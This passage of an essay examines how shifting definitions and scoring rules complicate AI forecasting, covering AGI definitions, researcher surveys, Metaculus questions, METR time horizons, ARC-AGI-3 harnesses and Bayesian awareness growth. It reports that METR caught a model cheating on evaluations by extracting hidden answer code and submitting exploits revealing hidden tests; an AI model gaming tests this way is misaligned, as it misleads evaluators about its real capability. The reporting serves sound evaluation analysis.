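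A forecaster could likewise judge a result by both the old meaning and the new one. If the answers are close, the shift in meaning hardly matters. For programmers they are far apart, so the result depends on which meaning the forecaster uses. The household's two figures have a true value between them because the household wanted the same things throughout and only changed what it bought. The two figures for programmers measure different things, so there is no true value between them.

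## Forecast questions whose terms change meaning

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is harder to define than "programmers' work", and far more forecasts depend on it. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, one experienced forecaster knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a precise question. A system can meet one definition of AGI while falling well short of another, and people have also changed which achievements they count as AGI.

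### The main definitions of AGI

The table gives the main definitions, most of which come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Definition | What a system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Economic value | Do most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| Typical worker | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
| Every task | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
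| Top expert | Match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Educated adult | Match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities |
| Autonomy | Form and pursue complex goals in many fields without instructions on method |
| AI research | Do all or nearly all the work of AI research |
| Transformation | Cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

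Researchers have used the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for two different definitions. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a system that can do most jobs as well as a typical worker, while Grace and colleagues used it for the "every task" definition in their surveys of AI researchers. A system that met the first definition might still fail the second because of one task. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to Grace and colleagues' results, which makes it seem that the surveyed researchers were forecasting something much easier.

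People using different definitions also disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the educated-adult definition, scored GPT-5 at 57% in 2025, with particularly low marks for long-term memory. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems should already count as AGI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for AI, would use a stricter standard but accepts that the question is now debatable.

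All but the last definition in the table describe a capability, and none describes deployment. That matters to a minister planning retraining, because workers lose their jobs only when employers use a system. Electricity took decades to go from capability to deployment, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Deployment may therefore follow much faster with AI, although many users doesn't mean that firms have reorganised their work. Sarma and colleagues add that broad abilities may be difficult to verify in a laboratory, so people may disagree even about when the capability first existed.

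Some policymakers prefer to define a threshold by the computing power a developer used to train a system. Computing power is easier to measure, but the same amount can produce systems of very different ability, and a developer can deliberately stay just below the threshold.

### One survey, two dates

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. They assigned the two questions at random, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording and not from who answered.

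Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later forecast for full automation to its also requiring deployment. But Grace and colleagues had told both groups of respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it.

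The researchers' answers were therefore inconsistent with each other, as answers had been in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey. The medians in that survey were about 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for full automation. The median for automating AI research, one of the tasks HLMI includes, was about 2104. One possible explanation is that the people asked about full automation had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may therefore have had hard cases in mind, while the others were thinking of AI in general.

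A forecaster who quotes the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should be able to say why it deserves more weight than the 2116 median for full automation. Changes between surveys are a better guide than the dates themselves, because Grace and colleagues kept the wording of each question the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI median moved from 2060 to 2047, and the full-automation median from 2164 to 2116. Respondents to both questions had come to expect faster progress, even though their dates were decades apart.

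Even with clearer wording, the researchers would have disagreed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. It is much easier to settle whether AI has solved such a problem than whether it has reached human level, so these experts probably disagreed about AI's progress rather than the question's meaning.

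### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

In January 2020 a Metaculus user named Anthony (2020) opened the question that now reads *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, called the target simply "artificial general intelligence", though the author conceded that his definition set a somewhat lower bar than some others. The adverb "weakly" came later, so the same achievement now has a humbler name. The older version requires a single system that can

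- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
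- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

The table shows how the forecast moved. The first row is from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), as it stood in August 2025, and the others are from later copies of Anthony's question and of Metaculus' list of questions. The last copy must be the most recent because it has 682 comments, compared with 617 in June 2026.

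| Copy | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | not shown | 17 October 2027 | not shown |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
| After June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved 14 months later, although AI systems improved a great deal. The median would have moved later even if forecasters had learned nothing except that the question was still open, so the shift does not necessarily mean they had become more pessimistic about AI.

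In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. Interpolating between the quartiles gives about 34% for dates before 20 June 2026. If on 20 June they had ruled out those dates and changed nothing else, their new median would have been the date by which the original forecast reached 67% (the 34% plus half of the remaining 66%), which is in spring 2029. Their actual median that June was June 2028, most of a year earlier. Other news had therefore led the forecasters, or at least those still forecasting, to expect an earlier date.

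This calculation slightly exaggerates the effect of waiting. The question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if judges recognise the success later, so forecasters in June 2026 could not entirely rule out the earlier dates.

### Whether the wording caused the delay

The wording could also have made the forecast date later, because some of the criteria can exclude very capable systems. Developers train their models on huge collections of web text, which probably contain far more than ten SAT papers, and they seldom publish a full list of the contents. A model could answer every SAT question correctly and still fail to qualify because of the limit on SAT papers in its training data. Models trained on more text are less likely to meet this limit, however good they are at mathematics.

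The Turing test has a similar problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. Companies also train their assistants to admit that they are machines and to refuse certain requests, so a judge can identify one by asking for something it won't do. Failing for that reason reflects company policy more than ability. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona and reported that judges in five-minute conversations took it for the human 73% of the time. It is debatable whether that test was "of the type" the question requires.

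A narrow system could also meet the criteria. A post on an effective altruism forum argues that none of them imply that an "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous. It suggests that somebody could train a model such as GPT-5 specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single system that could explain its answers, as the question requires, but it might be no better than before at anything else.

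The wording therefore helps explain why the question is still open, but it explains the shift in the median less well. Those obstacles already existed in August 2025, so they could have moved the median only if forecasters noticed them later. They are also easy to get around under the rules, because a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers can be enough to resolve the question.

Metaculus's harder question, about the first "general AI system", offers a rough check. According to Longterm Wiki, its criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test and general robotic abilities. The harder question has no limit on SAT papers. If the SAT limit and other peculiarities of the weaker question had held back its forecast, the harder question's forecast date should have moved closer faster than the weaker question's.

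In October 2025, the median forecast was about 2.0 years away for the weaker question and 7.6 years away for the harder one. In the last copy of Metaculus' list, the harder question's median was 8 November 2030. If that copy dates from late July 2026, the waits had fallen to about 1.1 and 4.3 years, a drop of roughly 44% each. This doesn't suggest that the weaker question's wording made its forecast later, although two questions are little evidence. Metaculus could test this by asking forecasters for a date without the SAT limit.

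### One system, three time horizons

Even a measurement with an exact definition can give several answers for one system. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it isn't how long the system can run. METR gives a system many software tasks of known length and fits a curve of the form

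probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

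METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that six succeed without cheating, eight fail and six cheat. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. These results suggest a horizon above 16 hours only in the last case.

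The right rule depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An employer who needs work done properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about computer break-ins might care more that Sol found the exploits, though a horizon that counts them as successes would still be a poor measure of that skill. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans when AI can complete "multiweek" software projects by itself. If "multiweek" means at least 80 hours of work, Sol was far short of that threshold under the first rule, just short under the second and well past it under the third.

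METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing systems. A question that asked only for "Sol's METR time horizon" would therefore be hard to resolve fairly. If the question specified METR's standard rule, the answer would be 11.3 hours, but forecasters would be scored against a number that METR doesn't trust.

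### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same private set of games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

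ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own products. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers turned off its adjustable reasoning effort, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

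The choice of harness had been in dispute since July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's original harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its complaint was reasonable. The original harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, which made it harder for Sol to learn a game, and customers do not use the model that way.

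ARC Prize now reports both the Standard harness score and the adapter score. It still uses the Standard harness to compare companies and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers can do. A forecaster who was asked in spring 2026 whether any system would exceed 90% by the end of the year could not have known that "a score on ARC-AGI-3" could soon mean either one.

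News reports also mixed scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, still very large for models released a few months apart.

The human comparison is ambiguous too. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures are compatible, because different people can solve different games and some need many more moves than others. Astra's 62.7% would then be below what humans can do collectively but probably above the average person's score, though there may be differences between the games.

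ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

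### Five ways to write a better question

Suppose a government asks, "Will AI reach human level by the end of 2035?" The table lists five rewrites of the question, with a rough judgement of each.

| Method | Rewritten question | Clarity | Relevance | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Will any system score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3's private games, with the Standard harness, by the end of 2035? | High | Low | Low to medium |
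| Basket of indicators | Will any system match a well-educated adult in at least nine of ten listed mental abilities by the end of 2035? | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Later panel | In January 2036, will most of 101 randomly chosen AI researchers agree that AI reached human level by the end of 2035? | Low beforehand, high afterwards | High | Fairly high |
| Meaning fixed by date | By the end of 2035, will any system be able to do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in October 2026? | Medium | High at first, then falling | Medium |
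| Consequences | In any year up to 2035, will fewer than half of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a paid job? | High | High, but late | High |

A forecast question based on a named test is easy to resolve if it also specifies the harness and the scoring rule. But developers can train for the test, and keeping the test questions private only partly prevents this because developers can practise on similar ones. The test also becomes less relevant if a system passes without the wider abilities that people associate with passing, as with the bar exam. This kind of forecast question is most useful over a year or two, before the test has had much time to lose relevance.

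A basket of tests is harder to game because a developer has to succeed at several at once, but the results are difficult to combine. Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten abilities equal weight, so a system that was perfect at nine and had no long-term memory would score 90%. Someone who wants an assistant to learn a job over several months would find that score very misleading. Requiring a minimum in every ability would fix this, but then one badly designed test could hold up the whole result. *Hurdles of using forecasting* also warns that a collection of similar questions takes more work to write and is dull to forecast.

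If a panel of judges votes on how a forecast question resolves, nobody has to define its terms in advance. The judges can consider abilities and failures that nobody anticipated, so their answer should still be meaningful to people at the time. Developers can't easily train a model to win the vote, although they could lobby the judges or influence who chooses them.

A larger panel is also more likely to match the majority view among researchers. If 60% of researchers would say yes, most members of a randomly chosen panel of three will say yes only 65% of the time, compared with about 98% for a panel of 101. Disputes over Metaculus' older AGI question go to a panel of just three, made up of the question's author and two experts he chooses.

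The panel's main disadvantage is that forecasters also have to predict how the judges will use the term. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will meet the 2026 standard by 2035, but a 40% chance that researchers will have raised the standard by then, and only a 50% chance that AI would meet the higher one. The forecast is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. A minister who saw only the 74% might overestimate the doubt about the technology.

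Fixing a term's meaning as of a stated date removes uncertainty about how that meaning will shift. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who study AI progress, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of "current fully remote jobs". The word "current" kept the target from moving as jobs changed. To resolve the question, someone still has to keep a description of those jobs and decide what would show that a system could do them. The test may also go unfunded if employers have abolished half of those jobs by 2035.

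A government that can afford two forecasts should ask for both the panel version and the dated version. If both used the same test of human level, such as whether AI can do the fully remote jobs, the difference between them would show how far forecasters expect the standard to move. In the example above, that difference is 16 percentage points.

Consequences are the hardest thing for an AI company to fake, and they are usually what governments care about. *Broad Timelines* suggests thresholds such as AI making half of people permanently unemployable, doubling the global rate of technological progress, or becoming able to take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals. It chooses these because many plans need to produce results before such changes happen.

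None of the three is easy to resolve. Nobody could know at the time that unemployment was permanent, or safely test whether AI was able to take over. The rewritten question in the table avoids this by counting jobs, but employment could also fall because of a depression or a generous new pension. Showing that AI was responsible would require the causal methods described earlier. A threshold based on consequences also gives no warning of dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet.

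*Hurdles of using forecasting* also points out that some outcomes change what the forecaster's reward is worth. A prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth would be worth little to a forecaster who had that wealth by then, so forecasters have a reason to answer No. Scoring intermediate questions that resolve sooner would reduce this problem but bring back the weaknesses of tests and baskets.

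### Whether AGI is a useful threshold at all

Some critics think rewording the question won't help because there is no single threshold to find. AI systems may remain excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and so never become "human-level" on any particular date. The survey results seem to support this view, since asking about tasks instead of occupations moved the researchers' median forecast by 69 years.

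*Broad Timelines* replies by comparing AGI to a cloud that hikers see around the top of a mountain. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud. The word "cloud" was still useful at the bottom, because from it they knew to bring ropes for the poor visibility. The paper argues that the concept of AGI is similarly useful while AGI is far off, but becomes much less useful as it gets close.

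This reply works for plans that don't depend on an exact date. Suppose differing definitions of AGI move its date by five years. If AGI is 40 years away, a university can ignore the difference when deciding whether to start training specialists. If it is three years away, the difference is longer than the wait, and a government has to say which abilities it is preparing for. The 69-year gap is less damaging than it looks, because the two survey questions should have had similar answers and the researchers seem not to have thought them through. But it shows that people can give very different forecasts of distant events without noticing that they disagree.

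The comparison to hikers entering a single cloud works less well if AI's abilities remain uneven. AI might pass expert level in programming a decade before it does in nursing. Sarma and colleagues expect that dangerous abilities in areas such as computer security and biology could appear before AGI by any definition. They also report that participants in 2024 planning exercises recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

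A government can use the term "AGI" to decide that it should start preparing, without agreeing on exactly when AI qualifies. It can then tie each precaution to the AI ability that makes it necessary. For example, precautions for hospital computer systems might depend on whether AI can break into a realistic copy of one.

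## Revising probabilities when a new possibility appears

A forecaster can assign a probability to a specific hypothesis only if somebody has thought of it, just as a government can tie a precaution to an AI ability only if somebody has thought of that ability. Bayes' rule moves probability between the possibilities on a forecaster's list, but a transformative technology can bring about something that was never on it. Philosophers call it "awareness growth" when someone considers a possibility or distinction for the first time.

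### Why evidence cannot add a hypothesis to the list

The probabilities of a complete list of rival hypotheses add up to 1. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to one hypothesis and 0.2 to another has nothing left for a third, so if she thinks of one later, she seems to have to give it a probability of 0. No evidence can then raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times any number is zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that physicists who reasoned this way would have given Einstein's general theory of relativity a probability of 0 when it appeared, and kept it there whatever they observed. Strictly speaking, they had given the theory no probability before then, because none of them had thought of it. Bayes' rule needs a starting probability and doesn't provide one for a new hypothesis.

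People's awareness grows by refinement when they split a possibility already on their list, and by expansion when they add one from outside it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a decision that could have involved both. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the climate, but few other people knew this until the 1970s. A planner who learned of it in 1904 could have refined "Iceland burns coal" by splitting it into burning coal with and without harmful warming. If she had then thought of large-scale solar power, she would have expanded her list of energy sources.

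### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. As Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it, the ratio between the probabilities of any two incompatible old hypotheses should stay the same:

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

P is the probability before awareness grows and P⁺ the probability afterwards. The rule covers only simple hypotheses, not their negations. If it also fixed the ratio of A to "not A", the probabilities of A and B could never change, which would leave no probability for a new possibility.

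The missile gap provides an example, with invented figures. Suppose an analyst in 1959 considers two explanations of the Soviet missile programme. Either the Soviet Union is about to deploy its first intercontinental missile widely (A), or the programme is in technical trouble (B). She first gives each a probability of 0.5. The missile then passes a series of tests, a result that had a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, so she raises the probability of A to 0.8 and lowers that of B to 0.2.

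She has only now thought of a third explanation (C), which is the true one. Soviet leaders may have decided to build a few of these missiles and wait for a better model. She judges that she would have given C a probability of 0.2 at the start, which leaves 0.4 each for A and B. Successful tests had a probability of 0.9 under C, since the leaders would still want the missile to work.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood of the tests | Product | New probability |
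|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide deployment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| B: technical trouble | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| C: a few, then a better model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

A is still four times as probable as B, but the probability of a wide deployment has fallen from 80% to 55% even though the analyst has observed nothing new.

The rule doesn't determine C's starting probability of 0.2. If she had chosen 0.05, C would have ended at 9%, and if she had chosen 0.5, it would have ended at 64%. A fair choice is also hard because she thought of C after seeing the tests, perhaps because it explained them so well. If she gives C a higher starting probability for that reason, she counts the tests twice, once in that probability and again in the likelihood.

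### New possibilities that favour one side

Reverse Bayesianism is plausible for the missiles because C gives the analyst no reason to favour A over B. Steele and Stefánsson argue that other new possibilities do give such a reason. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. The party would explain the lie without an affair, so an affair becomes less probable relative to friendship. The special theory of relativity similarly changed physicists' relative confidence in two older hypotheses, that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion and that it does not.

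Both of these are expansions, but a refinement can have the same effect. Suppose that in 1900 a city planner thinks electric and petrol cars are equally likely to dominate, but hasn't considered how far people will drive. She then realises that they may drive mostly within towns or mostly between them. She gives long journeys a probability of 0.8, and thinks petrol would win with probability 0.9 if people make long journeys and 0.3 if they stay in town. Her new probability for petrol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The ratio of her probability for petrol to that for electric has risen from 1 to about 3.5, because limited range is a disadvantage only for electric cars.

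In a similar example, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the person already had most of what she needed for the inference but could not have made it without a link that the new distinction supplied. They are responding to the objection that she was careless, which could also be made against the planner for not giving petrol 78% from the start.

A defender could also split the change into two steps. The planner first notices the distinction and keeps petrol and electric equal, then learns that long journeys favour petrol. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps for her to learn from. Writing the steps down separately may still be good practice because it lets readers see how much of the change came from her opinion about long journeys, but it doesn't show that the ratio should have stayed the same.

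*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents a further problem, using two cases with the same structure. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. The probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the landlord had to remain both as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant", the other tenant would get a probability of 0. It is more sensible to keep only Bob and the landlord equally likely, say at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to 0.6.

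In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should both stay at 0.5, but the 0.5 for tails should now be divided between the lion and Stonehenge. You started with the same probabilities as in the flat example, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both cases.

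To revise a forecast after thinking of a new technology, a forecaster needs to know how the choice between technologies will be made. Suppose she thinks a city's next buses are equally likely to run on hydrogen or on lithium batteries, and then thinks of sodium batteries. If the city will buy whichever technology first reaches a target range, sodium gives batteries another chance to win, so she might give hydrogen and lithium 0.4 each and sodium 0.2. If the council will instead choose between hydrogen and batteries on other grounds and let engineers pick the kind of battery later, sodium only takes some of lithium's share, and hydrogen stays at 0.5.

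Mahtani concludes that people can have attitudes towards a possibility before they consciously consider it, and that these attitudes affect how their probabilities should change. You would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant if Bob lived in what looked like communal housing, but astonished if you had often stayed in his small flat and never heard of anyone else. This explanation works well for possibilities that someone has overlooked. Mahtani does not try to apply it to radically new concepts, where it is harder to see what earlier attitude people could have had.

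### Which arguments for Bayes' rule survive

Philosophers have several arguments for using Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies six of them to cases where a new possibility appears without new evidence, and finds that they no longer lead to the same conclusion.

According to two of the arguments, people should choose the plan for updating that has the best expected results. These arguments place no limit on how anyone responds to a new possibility. To calculate the expected results, a person would need a probability for each way her awareness might grow, and she cannot consider a specific new possibility without becoming aware of it.

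Another two require today's probability to be a weighted average of the probabilities a person might hold later. This rules out almost nothing. A forecaster who jumps from 50% to 90% when she thinks of one possibility can satisfy the requirement if she would have dropped to 10% after thinking of a different one.

The remaining two arguments use a person's old probabilities to judge her new ones. They place no constraint on her new probabilities when she adds a possibility, because the old ones did not cover everything that could happen. If she instead splits an existing possibility, they imply that she must keep her old probabilities, so the city planner would have to leave petrol at 50%.

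Pettigrew thinks this last requirement applies only while she still accepts her old probabilities as her view of the world. She may stop accepting them if she realises she would have started with different ones had she known the full list. She can then choose new starting probabilities and apply all her evidence to them, as the missile analyst did. Usually this affects only a few beliefs. Thinking of a new political category may change her opinion of a friend's politics, but it won't change her estimate of the number of white rhinos.

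This seems right, although one of Pettigrew's examples seems to allow too much freedom. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal and assigns a quarter to each of the four categories, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half. Pettigrew considers this reasonable. But if it were reasonable in general, the bus forecaster could raise the probability of batteries from 50% to 95% by listing twenty kinds of battery. Equal shares make sense only if she has a better reason than the labels to treat the categories as equally likely.

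A forecaster also cannot leave all her probabilities unchanged. Suppose she gives a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and keeps those probabilities after realising that Jan could also be a leftist. She would then pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. She breaks even if one of the bets wins and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. Since she can lose money but cannot make any, she should give the new possibility some probability.

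### Reserving probability for "something else"

A forecaster could prepare for hypotheses she hasn't thought of by reserving some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. If she later thinks of a new hypothesis, she can take its probability from this reserve. Bayes' rule also works normally, since her hypotheses now cover every possibility.

She could use her own record to decide how much to reserve. Steele and Stefánsson cite a model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that bases the reserve on a person's past experience of limited awareness. If the right answer was missing from 3 of her last 20 lists, the observed share is 15%. The general form of Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s successes in n trials, gives 4/22, or 18%. If the right answer had never been missing from the 20 lists, the rule would give about 5%, which is safer than reserving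 nothing.

A record of how often someone overlooks outcomes is useful only if the new list resembles the old ones. Someone who rarely overlooks an outcome when forecasting next year's prices may overlook many when listing what a technology will do over thirty years. But a record can justify reserving some probability for unlisted outcomes even when nobody can say what they might be. In the 1920s Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. Steele and Stefánsson note that this worked, while some other introductions of biological pest controls went less well. An official considering another introduction could reasonably allow for harms that nobody has listed.

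It is harder to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. That likelihood is an average over all the unlisted hypotheses:

P(E | something else) = Σ P(E | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | something else)

E is the evidence and each Cᵢ is a hypothesis that the forecaster hasn't thought of, so she cannot fill in either term. Suppose the missile analyst had started with 0.45 each for A and B and 0.1 for a catch-all, "something else". If successful tests had a probability of 0.9 under the catch-all, it would rise to 17% and A would end at 67%. If they had a probability of 0.2, the catch-all would fall to 4% and A would end at 77%. The analyst can say that A is four times as probable as B, but she can give only a range for the probability of A.

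Many philosophers therefore want to exclude the catch-all from the calculation. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson says their argument has three premises.

1. People don't understand what a catch-all hypothesis says.
2. Nobody can give a sensible probability to a hypothesis they don't understand.
3. We should reject any theory of belief that relies on hypotheses to which nobody can give a sensible probability.

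The argument is against orthodox Bayesianism, which requires people to follow the laws of probability and update by Bayes' rule, over a range of possibilities that stays fixed as their awareness grows. De Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism mainly by denying the second premise. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may be confident that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems without knowing what else it could be. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed may be confident that the true theory is one nobody has formulated. You can also understand what novels and poems are and have no idea which of them a stranger would give you.

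De Canson also argues that people cannot avoid assigning a probability to the catch-all. Anyone who has a probability for "the book is a novel or a collection of poems" must also have one for its negation, which is the catch-all. Expansion is then a kind of refinement, because thinking of short stories splits "something else" into short stories and everything that remains.

De Canson is right that people can sometimes give "something else" a well-supported probability. But a reason for reserving a large probability often doesn't supply a likelihood. The physicist who expects current theories to fail, for example, still can't say how probable a particular experimental result would be under the unknown theory that replaces them. The defence also leaves open how much of the reserve a new hypothesis should take and whether the ratio between the old hypotheses should change, so it wouldn't help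 the bus forecaster. Nor would it help people who are convinced that their list is complete, since they would reserve nothing. De Canson regards this last difficulty as part of an older problem, which is that orthodox Bayesianism requires people to recognise every necessary truth.

Steele and Stefánsson allow people to use a catch-all but doubt that rationality requires it, and Romanovskiy argues that anyone who includes one should leave its probability indefinite. For a forecaster who has to advise a government, a rough range seems better than a precise figure or no figure. She can report that A is four times as probable as B and that something other than A or B has a probability between 4% and 17%, and she can state the assumptions she used to get that range.

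### Popper and MacIntyre on predicting new ideas

Some philosophers have argued that no method could predict certain new ideas, however much probability a forecaster reserved for them. Karl Popper made this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a critique of theories that claim to predict the course of history.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover in future.
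3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that a scientist or machine trying to predict its own future results could finish the prediction only once it had reached those results. We cannot learn something tomorrow if we already know it today. The conclusion applies to history only so far as history depends on new knowledge. Popper accepted that social scientists could make other predictions, such as what will happen in an economy under stated conditions.

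Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In *After Virtue* (1981), he applied a version of the argument to concepts.

1. To predict an invention, someone has to say what it will be.
2. If the invention consists mainly of a radically new concept, saying what it will be requires working out that concept.
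3. Anyone who has worked out the concept has already made the invention.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept.

MacIntyre imagines someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When someone asks him what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and realises he has just invented it. This resembles Pettigrew's point that considering a specific new possibility already makes you aware of it.

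The third premise is true of the concept but not always of the working device. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a team in Chicago built the first reactor nine years later. During those years, anyone who knew the idea could have forecast when someone would make it work. Similarly, a forecast of when AI will do programmers' jobs combines concepts people already have, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule it out.

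Many apparent surprises are less radical than the wheel. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a greenhouse effect at the global level, from wholly new concepts, such as the electron before the late nineteenth century. Forecasters can search for new combinations by taking each thing a technology does and asking what it might affect, but they could not have found the concept of an electron this way.

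### Forecasting an invention without its concept

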